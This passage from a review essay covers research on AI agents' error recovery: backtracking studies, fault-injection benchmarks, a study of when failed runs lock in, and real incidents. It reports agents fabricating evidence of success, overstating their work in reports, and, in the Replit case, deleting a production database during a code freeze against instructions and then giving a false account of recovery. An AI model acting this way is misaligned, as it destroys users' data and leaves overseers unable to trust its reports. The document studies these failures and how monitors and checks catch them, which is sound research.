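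In Wang and colleagues' tests, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more changes of approach. But the models also changed approach more often on harder problems, so difficulty could produce much of this correlation.

It helps to compare several attempts at the same problem, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did, but it is also important to compare them at the same stage. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi divided each attempt into 20 equal parts. In the last part of wrong attempts at AIME 2024, 21% to 25% of passages contained at least a moderate backtrack, compared with 4% to 5% in correct attempts. Differences in length don't explain this gap, but differences in difficulty could, because the comparison pools all the problems from that year.

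A sign that an attempt is likely to fail may still be a bad rule for stopping it. In the same AIME data, discarding every attempt longer than 12,000 words raised accuracy from 73.2% across all attempts to 80.6% among those kept. But it removed 29.9% of the attempts, and these figures imply that about 56% of those were correct.

Even comparing attempts at the same problem can't show whether backtracking itself helps, because a model may backtrack only after it has made an error. To find out, researchers have to change how much a model backtracks. The switching penalty and the undo option both do this while keeping the problems the same, so harder puzzles can't explain why GPT-OSS did worse with undo. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) limited the length of models' reasoning on tasks that required them to work out what other people believe. Long reasoning was associated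 with failure on these tasks, and limiting it reduced the problem, which is better evidence of harm than the correlation alone.

Such changes can have side effects. A length limit cuts useful calculation as well as useless reconsideration, and the undo option came with different instructions.

A more precise experiment would start when a model is about to change its approach and run many continuations from that point, blocking the change in half of them. Both groups would then have the same problem and the same work so far. If 12 of 20 continuations succeeded when the change was blocked and only 6 of 20 when it was allowed, the model was probably leaving a good idea too early. *SteadyThought* (2026) uses part of this method to train models. It finds points where a model switches, makes the model follow its previous thought to a final answer, and then teaches it to persist with promising thoughts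 without discouraging every switch.

### Whether the patterns persist in newer models

*SteadyThought* reports underthinking in Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, which often has a promising thought early on and then switches many times. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, studied the same model on logic puzzles, arithmetic puzzles and planning tasks, where a program could check whether an abandoned line of reasoning could still lead to a solution. The model was right to give up in half the cases that a search for switching words had flagged as underthinking, because the abandoned line could not have led to a solution. Penalizing those words would therefore suppress good backtracking about as often as bad.

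Li and colleagues also found that abandoning a workable line of reasoning mostly wasted tokens. The typical detour took up about 21% of the attempt, but the model usually still reached the answer. The odds of a wrong answer were only 7% higher than in attempts of the same length on the same task, but about ten times as high when the model gave an answer that contradicted the task or its own earlier results.

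This evidence weakens the claim that underthinking causes many wrong answers, but it has two limits. Expert reviewers confirmed only 32% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as underthinking. And if abandoning a good idea does harm by making an attempt longer, comparing attempts of equal length will hide some of that harm.

The evidence on the most capable current models concerns the total amount of reasoning. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) reports that raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times as many tokens. On a coding benchmark, GLM-5.3 improved from 31.4% to 34.5% with about 50% more tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% on one benchmark at the lowest effort and 97.3% at the highest, but dipped to 72.3% in between.

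The same paper's results on real coding tasks are less clear. In one version of a 44-task pilot, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 59.1% to 79.5%, but in the other it started and ended at 50.0%. Runs that cost more than $5 counted as failures, which puts high effort at a disadvantage.

More reasoning therefore still tends to improve average scores, which would be surprising if overthinking were the main problem. But these averages could include tasks where extra reasoning lowers scores, and they don't show how much of that reasoning is backtracking. At higher effort, a model may be following each idea further, trying more ideas, or checking its answer more often.

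## Injecting faults to test recovery

An agent's own errors are an uneven test of recovery because they are more common on hard tasks and differ between agents. Evaluators get more control by injecting faults. They place the same error in every agent's run and compare the result with a run of the same task without it. Researchers have done this by inserting false statements into models' written reasoning, but most tests of agents put the fault in a tool or in the environment.

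### Designing the test

Suppose an agent has to look up a customer's order, convert the price into euros and email the customer a refund offer. An evaluator wants to know what the agent does when the currency converter fails.

The evaluator first chooses a fault. The currency converter could time out once, to test whether the agent tries again, or shut down for good, to test whether it finds another tool. It could also return an exchange rate that looks plausible but is wrong, to test whether the agent notices the error.

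Injecting the fault at a fixed point that every agent has to pass, such as the first call to the converter, makes the comparison fairer than choosing a point at random. If the faulty action changes something outside the agent, for example by sending an email, the exact timing matters too. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faults that occur before the change, partway through it, and after it but before the agent gets a response. An agent should resend an email that never reached the mail server, but if only the confirmation was lost, resending would duplicate the email, as with the timed-out payment described earlier.

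A fault's severity can mean how long it lasts, how many routes to the goal it closes, or how many steps pass before the agent can respond. For example, one failed call to the converter is mild, while a permanent shutdown is severe.

Next, the evaluator has to check that the agent can still succeed. If the converter is permanently down, the agent needs a second converter or a published rate. If the rate is wrong, the agent needs some way to find that out. Runs in which success is impossible are best scored separately. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and in one condition withdrew a permission that the task required, so success was impossible. In one experiment, all 288 runs in that condition failed. Including them in an average lowers every agent's score without measuring recovery.

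The matched run uses the same task, model, scaffold and settings, without the injected fault. The evaluator then scores the repair (did the agent obtain a correct rate?) and the final result (did the customer receive exactly one email with the right amount?).

Matched runs can reveal problems unrelated to the fault. In Gupta's main experiment, 318 of 1,879 runs left the right files and records in GitLab but failed the full requirements, usually because the agent had skipped files that the task told it to read. In one set of 32 runs without an injected fault, GPT-4.1 always produced the right final state but met all the requirements in only 17.

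A log should also record whether the fault occurred, since an agent may never call the faulty tool. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), 55 of 450 runs received no fault. These runs make a poor control group because the agent made no tool call at all in 29 of them, and the unaffected cases had lower scores even when no faults were injected.

### The paired recovery rate

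Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks without faults and 44 with them. Dividing 44 by 80 gives a recovery rate of 55%. But only 40 of the 44 are among the original 80:

| | Solved with fault | Failed with fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without fault | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Failed without fault | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The agent solved the other four tasks only when there was a fault. Faults rarely help, so this was probably luck, and it tells us nothing about recovery. The paired recovery rate leaves these tasks out. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the agent solves task i without the fault and 0 otherwise, and let Fᵢ be the same for the run with the fault. The rate is

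∑ CᵢFᵢ / ∑ Cᵢ = 40/80 = 50%

Sah and colleagues, whose benchmark is the source of the 53% rate of duplicated effects quoted earlier, used this measure in 2,880 matched pairs of runs, where the fault was a lost acknowledgement. Agents built on two small Llama models completed 83.5% of runs without the fault and 39.0% of runs with it, and the paired recovery rate was 46.7%. The simple ratio is also 46.7%, because every success with the fault came from a pair whose clean run had succeeded. The two measures differ when agents are less consistent. Neither can be calculated if the agent never succeeds without the fault, as happened on one of the tasks.

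Inconsistent agents also lower the paired rate, because an agent may fail its second attempt at a task even if the fault had no effect. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on multi-step tasks and found that two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure fell to 39.9% when a tool was missing, but stayed within the normal variation between runs when the fault was a timeout, a renamed parameter or a false value.

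Evaluators therefore also need a second clean run. If the agent in the example solved 72 of its 80 tasks again in that run, a harmless fault would produce a paired rate of about 90%. Evaluators should compare the observed 50% with that 90%, not with 100%.

Pairing also helps when comparing two ways of handling a fault. Gupta gave GPT-4o mini either recovery advice or a neutral reminder to take another turn. Of 216 pairs, only the run with advice succeeded in 2, only the run with the reminder succeeded in 20, and the other 194 were ties. Advice *lowered* the success rate by 8.3 percentage points. In all 20 pairs where only the run with the reminder succeeded, the agent given advice had hit a rate limit and stopped, although its tools were still available. The cause may have been an instruction in the advice to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked.

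With GPT-4.1, advice appeared to raise success by 1.1 points, but 28 of the 216 pairs had no usable result. Depending on how the missing runs would have ended, the true difference could be between −4.6 and +11.1 points. Reporting this range is better than dropping those runs without saying so, especially if faults make runs more likely to crash.

### False but plausible tool output

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task has one version without a fault and four versions with a fault. An *explicit* fault returns an error, such as "404", while an *implicit* fault returns false data in the normal format, such as a negative stock count. A *transient* fault affects only the first call, so a retry works. A *permanent* fault stays, so the agent has to switch to another tool, or stop in the 100 tasks that have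 no alternative.

If several tools can do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by its choice of tool. The other tools keep working.

ToolMaze's perturbation recovery rate is the number of runs in which the agent met the fault and recovered, divided by the number in which it met the fault. Retrying, switching or stopping counts as recovery when it suits the fault, even if the agent later fails the task for another reason. These are the averages for nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

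| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Implicit | 27.7% | 17.6% |

On average, the recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for implicit faults than for explicit ones. The gap was smaller for permanent faults, mainly because agents handled even explicit permanent faults badly.

The agents in this table had a prompt that warned them about tool failures and outlined ways to recover. They did much worse without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed about 71% of tasks when there were no faults. With transient false output, it completed only 6.8% without the warning and 43.3% with it. Agents can evidently handle more false output when they expect it. But Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs with faults, so they could not measure whether it makes agents distrust correct output.

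Agents often raise false alarms even without a warning. Kraishan's agents flagged 59% of plausible wrong values, but they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs with no planted fault, so some of the 59% were probably false alarms too. Reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their plans more often, and the two groups recovered about equally well.

False values barely affected the final state in Kraishan's tests but caused a large drop in ToolMaze. One likely reason is that a false value does little harm unless later steps depend on it, and ToolMaze puts the fault on the route to the goal, where they do.

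Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to agents trusting tool output too much, but that is probably only part of the explanation. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) added a program that checks each tool result against patterns from normal runs and warns the agent when something looks wrong. On 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with implicit faults, the warnings raised average completion across four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. Each warning also listed tools the agent could try next. In a separate test, warnings without the list did no better than no warning. Agents therefore seem to need help finding another way to proceed as well as noticing the fault.

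An agent that uses a false value may not yet have seen evidence against it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline tool that reports a successful flight change but leaves the reservation as it was. One agent reads the unchanged reservation and still tells the customer that the flight has changed. Another tells the customer first and reads the reservation afterwards. In 44 runs across the paper's tests, the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence came before the agent's first use of the information in only 17 of these runs. In the other 27, the agent's fault was failing to check first rather than dismissing evidence it had seen.

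ToolMaze's original scaffold also had a flaw, which *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) identified and fixed. If a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the scaffold ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the record, so the model treated the others as if they had run. This may have affected some of the published scores, both for runs with a planted fault and for runs without one.

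### Recovery and model size

Zhu and colleagues also compared six models whose sizes are public. For every tenfold increase in size, the success rate without injected faults rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.88, so ordinary task completion improved 3.66 times as fast as recovery.

Six models are too few to establish this. They come from four families and differ in much more than size. In the Qwen3.5 family, the larger model has more than ten times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its success rate without faults was only 0.5 points higher in one set of runs (42.0% against 41.5%) and 6.5 points higher in another (44.5% against 38.0%). The slope of 17.85 therefore seems to reflect differences between families more than size itself. The results do show that a model's score on ordinary tasks is a poor substitute for testing its recovery.

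### Blocked routes

In ToolMaze, the replacement for a broken tool is usually readily available. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent search for one. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, and the agent sees only the tools its searches return. Each task requires at least five different tool calls, with one call's output used as another's input.

To block a route, the benchmark replaces a tool that the agent needs. For example, the replacement for a tool that looks up a refund's status may return an error message, return a useless value such as "tuna", or do a related task, such as looking up the order's status. A program checks that at least one complete route always remains.

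GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks with nothing blocked, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one. The route's length may explain part of the last drop, because accuracy also fell on longer tasks when nothing was blocked. A matched run with only that route and no broken tools would separate the effect of length from the effect of broken tools.

Wrong values did more damage than error messages or misleading tools. In a closer analysis of four models, agents passed a value from a silently broken tool into a later call in 42.2% of cases. They never passed an error message into a later call, although they sometimes kept searching for tools that would have used the missing result.

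Agents also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 reported that it could not find the answer in 80.6% of its failures on blocked tasks, even though the prompt stated that every task was solvable. Gemini 3.5 Flash mostly kept searching until the run ended, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B usually gave a wrong answer. Which failure is worst depends on how the agent is used. Giving up on a solvable task is a failure to recover, but in customer service it does less harm than giving a customer false information.

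Whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues told it to continue exploring, up to five times per task, but most models gained less than five percentage points. When agents made an unproductive tool call in a failed run on a blocked task, 71.1% of the time they had already found at least one tool that would have moved them forward, so their difficulty was often in choosing the right tool rather than finding it.

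### Faults inside the model

Bits in computer memory occasionally flip from 0 to 1 or the reverse, which can alter the numbers, or weights, that make up a model. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, simulated this by flipping two bits in one randomly chosen weight. The damage lasted the whole run, so the damaged model had to repair its own errors. The researchers compared more than 4,300 of these runs with more than 2,400 clean ones.

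They measured recovery on AgentDojo, the only one of their three benchmarks where an agent has several turns. An agent recovered if it completed the user's task correctly after the error. A malformed tool call has a structural error, such as a missing argument. In a "token storm", the model repeats a single token until it reaches the limit for its turn.

| Model | Malformed calls: frequency | Malformed calls: recovery | Token storms: frequency | Token storms: recovery |
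|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.0% | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.4% | 25.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0% |

Some agents repaired malformed calls after noticing that the change they wanted had not happened. Others did so after comparing the call with the tool's description and finding the mismatch.

The zeros for token storms reflect the scaffold as much as the models. A token storm contains no valid action, so AgentDojo classes the agent as making no progress and ends the run before it has a chance to recover. A scaffold that discarded the turn and tried again might rescue some of these runs, although the weight would still be damaged.

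The faults raised the average number of output tokens by 38.0%, but 96.0% of the extra tokens came from runs with token storms. Successful repairs therefore account for very little of the increase, which Rubey and colleagues cite as evidence that recovery uses many tokens.

After some faults, the model still wrote fluent text and valid tool calls but used a wrong number or changed the wrong transaction. Checking the format of a call will not catch these errors.

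### Starting from another agent's failed run

A failed attempt leaves a messier state than a single injected fault. To build Recovery-Bench, the company Letta had a weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempt command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench (*Introducing Recovery-Bench*, 2025). Letta then asked stronger models to finish the tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed, starting with the files as it had left them.

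The stronger models averaged 26.3% on the original tasks and 11.2% on Recovery-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest of the five models from a clean start, at 34.8%, but came third in recovery, where GPT-5 came first despite scoring only 20.2% from a clean start.

The fall from 26.3% to 11.2% probably overstates the damage, because Recovery-Bench contains only tasks that GPT-4o mini failed, which are likely to be harder. Suppose GPT-4o mini had solved 10% of the original tasks and the stronger models always solved those too. Their average on the remaining tasks would then be (26.3 − 10)/90, or about 18%, even from a clean start. A matched test would run the stronger models on the same tasks with clean files.

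Letta also varied what the models received from the failed attempt. They did best with only its files, worse with a summary of it, and worst with its full history. All three versions used failed runs, so the selection of harder tasks does not explain this pattern.

### Inserted errors and a model's own errors

The main objection to fault injection is that an inserted error may not be one the model would make. This matters less for tool faults, because real tools time out and return bad data whichever model is using them. With tool faults, the problem is that the test's mix of faults may differ from the mix in real use. If the four kinds of fault in ToolMaze were equally common, the models would recover from about 41% of them. If 85% of faults were explicit and transient and the other three kinds made up 5% each, the same models would recover from about 73%. A benchmark's average recovery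 rate therefore can't predict recovery in real use unless the evaluator weights each kind of fault by how often it occurs there.

The objection is stronger when the inserted error is meant to represent the agent's own mistake. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) intercepted an agent's tool call and changed one argument before the tool ran, for example from London to Manchester. The agent had asked about London and received an answer about Manchester, so it could spot the mismatch. If the agent had confused the cities itself, the answer would have matched its request.

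In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this by using errors that agents really made. They collected about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop tasks described earlier. Human experts located the wrong action that caused each failure, sorted these actions into 11 types, and corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes. The resulting benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, has 1,216 test cases.

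Each test replays the run through the wrong action and a set number of further steps (the error depth). A new agent then takes over with the earlier steps in its context and tries to finish the task. A model judges whether the agent recognizes the error immediately (awareness), and the benchmark separately records whether the agent completes the task.

| Agent | Awareness | Success at depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
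|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 33.9% | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% |

Every agent here succeeded less often as depth increased. The longer an error went uncorrected, the further the computer's state was from what it should have been, and the more misleading history the agent had in its context. The drop between depths 1 and 5 is easier to interpret than the drop between 0 and 1, because the paper is inconsistent about whether depth 0 includes the wrong action. Errors in planning or in judging progress were much harder to recover from than slips such as a misplaced click.

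Working alone, GPT 5.1 noticed about as many errors as it did with Jedi-7B, a model that helps it locate items on the screen, but it succeeded far less often. Bu and colleagues take this as evidence that recovery requires more than noticing an error. That is surely right, but both agents' success rates fell by about half between depths 0 and 5, so much of the gap between them may reflect how well they can operate a computer.

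A training experiment gives more direct evidence that the origin of an error matters. Bu and colleagues trained a small model on 100,000 examples, of which 10,000 showed someone noticing or correcting a mistake. The model succeeded in 11.5% of the GUI-RobustEval tests when those 10,000 came from human mistakes, and in 19.5% when they came from agents' mistakes. With the same switch, its success rate on ordinary OSWorld tasks rose from 16.1% to 18.8%. The two sets of examples were also collected differently, which may explain part of the gain.

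GUI-RobustEval only partly addresses the objection. Its errors come from a pool of 12 agents, so the agent under test usually starts from another agent's mistake, translated into its own format. To test an agent on its own errors, an evaluator has to let it fail and then restart it from that run, as Hu and colleagues did with the failed desktop runs described earlier. Even then, the restarted agent may choose differently than it did in the failed run, because its choices are partly random.

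*ReflectPO* (2026) counted the errors Qwen3-8B made on its own in two sets of tool-use tasks, without injecting any. A judge model found errors in 79% of the runs on one set and 96% on the other. The agent later recovered from 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that contained any. These rates are far below the 81.4% for explicit, transient faults in ToolMaze. The models and tasks differ, but a high score on planted timeouts is weak evidence of how often an agent will correct its own mistakes.

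Because natural errors differ from one agent to the next, inserted faults are better for comparing agents. To predict how a particular agent will do in use, it is better to study the errors it makes itself.

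## When errors lock in and what agents do next

Planted errors show how agents respond to problems the evaluator chose. To learn how agents' own mistakes lead to failure, Zhao and colleagues traced failed command-line runs from the decisive error to the final step. Their collection includes the run in which an agent built a website in the wrong folder.

The study used runs by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each working in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench. It kept the 89 tasks that all 21 combinations of model and scaffold had attempted, which left 1,794 complete runs with more than 63,000 steps. Of these, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed.

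Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then two people independently reviewed every failed run and decided the final labels. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. But both reviewers started from the same draft, which probably raised their agreement.

### Three marks in a failed run

The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run. The *decisive error* is the one that determines the failure. It need not be the run's first error, and the annotators could identify it only because they knew how the run ended. *Lock-in* comes next and is the step after which they saw no further correct recovery. The *first visible sign* is the step where something in the record, such as an error message or a failed check, first exposes the error, though some runs have no such step.

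The fix window is the number of steps from the decisive error to lock-in. The observability lag is the number of steps from lock-in to the first visible sign of the error. For example, an agent might make the decisive error at step 4, after which the run locks in at step 7 and a check first exposes the error at step 14. The fix window is then three steps and the lag is seven. The lag is negative if the sign appears before lock-in.

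Half of the failed runs had reached their decisive error by step 7 and lock-in by about step 12. The median first visible sign came at around step 16, and the median failed run lasted 27 steps.

The median fix window was only one step, even though these two medians are about five steps apart. The difference between two medians can be far from the median difference. If three runs have their decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 30 and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 31, the medians are 7 and 12, but the windows last 10, 1 and 1 steps, so the median window is one step.

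The recovery windows also varied widely. In 39.1% of failed runs, there was no step for a repair before lock-in, while 239 runs (20%) stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

Annotators judge lock-in in hindsight. Zhao and colleagues call these errors only "empirically unrecoverable" because they never saw the agent recover, which doesn't prove that recovery was impossible. If an agent never returns to an error, the annotators will place lock-in soon after it, even if the repair would have been easy. The website run was marked as locked in at step 6, but the agent could probably still have moved its pages into the right folder when git returned an error at step 23. A short fix window therefore shows how soon agents stopped making useful corrections. Testing whether the run could still have succeeded requires restarting it from later steps.

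The collection also leaves out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, so it excludes agents that got stuck in a loop until time ran out. The true number of steps after lock-in may therefore be higher than the study's figure.

### Whether a monitor could have noticed

The annotators knew how every run ended. To see what someone could have noticed during a run, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of each one and asked whether it had already locked in. They tested 2,659 such beginnings, taken from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

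The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18.2% of locked-in cases when given the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. It flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before lock-in, so it mostly confirmed failures that had already happened.

The requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share of these cases the monitor caught from 3% to 22%. For obstacles in the environment, the share rose only from 38% to 42%, presumably because an agent that keeps hitting an obstacle leaves plenty of evidence in the record. Anyone building such a monitor should give it the full task description. If their agents fail less than half the time, they should also expect more false alarms than they would infer from the 82%.

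### Unverified assumptions as the main cause

For each decisive error, the annotators also recorded what had triggered it.

| Type of cause | Cause | Share of decisive errors |
|---|---|---|
| Misused information | Acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| | Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
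| | Acting before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Lack of knowledge or skill | Not knowing the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| | Failing to carry out a reasonable plan | 8.8% |
| Environment and other | An obstacle outside the agent's control | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues call the first five causes epistemic, meaning that the information needed to avoid the error was available but the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. These causes accounted for 57.9% of decisive errors overall, ranging from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus2.

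They conclude that agents fail more often because they misuse information than because they lack ability, but the two are hard to separate. They say the agent made an unverified assumption when it took "sudo: not found" to mean it lacked permission, but it may not have known what the message meant. Keeping a requirement in mind for 30 steps is also an ability. In practice, unverified assumptions differ because a quick check can often expose them, as running `pwd` would have done in the website run.

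Other evidence favours checking early. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) found that coding agents succeed more often if they gather context before editing, avoid premature patches and put effort into validation. An agent's first ten steps show whether it starts by reading or by patching. By that point, more than half of the failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' collection had already gone wrong. Agents kept to the same strategy on simple and complex tasks, so task difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference in success. However, more capable models may be both more careful and better at fixing bugs, so making a weaker agent read first might help less than the correlation suggests.

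### Recovery in successful and failed runs

Errors also occurred in 71% of successful runs, so Zhao and colleagues point to two other differences between success and failure. Recoveries took a median of 5 steps in successful runs, while failed attempts at recovery took 12. Agents also responded to error signals far more often in successful runs than in failed ones (92% against 37%, as noted earlier).

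Failed recoveries are longer partly by definition, because a successful recovery ends when the agent fixes the error, while a failed one can continue until the agent gives up or the run ends. Failed runs probably also contained harder errors.

Even so, the time an agent has already spent on a repair helps predict whether it will succeed. Suppose that half of all errors are repairable, and that agents repair half of the remaining repairable ones every five steps. Of 100 errors, 75 are still open after five steps and 25 of those are repairable, so an open error has a 33% chance of being repairable. That chance falls to 20% after ten steps and about 6% after twenty. This fits Zhao and colleagues' advice to limit how long an agent spends on a repair, but the chance falls gradually, and the medians alone aren't enough to determine where to set the limit.

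The gap between 92% and 37% is also hard to interpret. Error signals appeared in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones, so the 92% must refer only to successful runs that had a signal. More importantly, the comparison counts only responses made while recovery was still possible. In failed runs, this excludes any response after lock-in, and the median first visible sign came about four steps later than the median lock-in. Many of these agents probably had no visible sign to respond to before lock-in. Successful runs have no lock-in, so a response at any step could count. A fairer test would compare how agents respond to the same signal at the same stage of a task.

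### What agents do after lock-in

Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent did in most of the steps after lock-in and by whether it recognized that something was wrong. They count every step after lock-in as wasted.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
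| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Running checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claiming success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem wasted the most steps in total. These agents detected an error but misdiagnosed its cause, though each repair could look reasonable on its own. Repeating the same approach was less common but wasted about 20% more steps per run on average (29/15 against 39/24). The median for repetition was lower, so a few of these runs must have been very long. A scaffold can catch a repeating agent by checking for near-identical actions, but this check will miss a series of different repairs based on the same wrong diagnosis.

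Running checks is the most common behaviour, and the one that "wasted" describes least well. An agent doesn't know that its run has locked in, and a check might help it find out. The same checks could have saved the run a few steps earlier. Zhao and colleagues emphasize that 82% of the agents carried on without making progress, but their own monitor also failed to recognize most locked-in runs.

Fabricating success was the main behaviour in 15% of runs, but it also occurred in others. Agents claimed results or completion based on false evidence at some point in 26% of failed runs, or about 17% of all runs in the collection. In 41% of the runs with fabrication, the agent also showed another unproductive behaviour. For example, an agent might spend 20 steps on the wrong repair and then write the expected output into a file by hand.

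Zhao and colleagues describe fabrication as a response to failure, not a cause of it, because 84% of it began at or after lock-in and the median start was the lock-in step itself. This is plausible, but their definition of lock-in would produce much the same pattern even if fabrication were the cause. An agent that starts to fake a result has usually stopped trying to get a real one, so annotators looking for the last chance of a correct recovery will tend to place lock-in there. We can't tell from the data whether the agent fabricated because the task had become impossible or made the run unrecoverable by fabricating.

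If an agent falsely reports success, someone may deploy broken software. Zhao and colleagues recommend verifying claims of success independently, especially late in a run.

The models in this study succeeded in only 34% of their runs. Newer models solve many of the tasks that these models failed, so the newer models' remaining failures may have different causes and a different mix of behaviours after lock-in.

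### Agents that damaged data

In the best-known incident of this kind, in July 2025, Replit's agent, which writes and runs code, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr. It did so during a code freeze, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission. He also complained of faked data and false statements, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

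The agent's most consequential false statement was about recovery. According to Fortune (2025), it told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. Vanlightly, a software engineer, points out that Lemkin succeeded only because he went against the agent's advice. A user who believed the agent would have had no reason to try. Even then, the data might not have been lost permanently, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

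It is unclear why the agent gave the wrong answer. Lemkin thought that it had either made up the answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Tom's Hardware reports that when he pressed it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment". This is weak evidence of what happened, because a language model can write a convincing explanation of its behaviour without access to the cause. SFist (2025) notes that much of the public evidence comes from screenshots that Lemkin posted.

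In two widely reported cases from 2026, the agents admitted the damage. In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), it reported that the database was gone and that it was to blame. Backups restored only part of the data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September and then apologized.

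An agent's honest report of an error is useful mainly if something can still be restored. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that in April an agent erased three months of customer data at the company PocketOS in nine seconds. That was too fast for anyone watching the run to realistically step in.

News stories can't show how often agents misreport their mistakes. People usually notice a deleted database, but a user who believes a false report may never discover the problem.

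### False claims in everyday work reports

Complete records of ordinary sessions are a better source. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compares 435 of the agents' work reports with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37.2%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported, and 100 of those reports contained two or more.

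The sample covers all kinds of work, including sessions where nothing had gone wrong. The label "unfaithful" doesn't mean that the agent intended to mislead. One researcher annotated the reports and another checked the annotations, so the two judgments were not fully independent.

Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for an older version of the software, and the new version had not started yet.

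In another case, a developer's program failed because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said this would ensure the tables existed. The developer restarted the server and saw the same errors. The agent only then found that its code discarded every database command, because each one began with a comment.

The agents in these cases had done real work and often run real checks, but those checks did not prove what the agents reported. A reader looking for invented evidence would miss these unproven claims. The reader has to check which version the agent tested and whether the test covered the behaviour the user wanted.

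When a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. In the slowest tenth of cases, it took more than 32 minutes. These figures don't account for false claims that users never noticed.

A second model can catch many of these claims. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find any unfaithful claims in a report, it found 59.7% of those the annotators had marked. With a procedure that checked each claim for the kinds of mistake seen in the earlier cases, it found 87.0%, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. It mostly did much better than the monitor that looked for lock-in, but its task was easier because it could compare a specific claim with the whole record up to the report, while the monitor had to judge an unfinished run.

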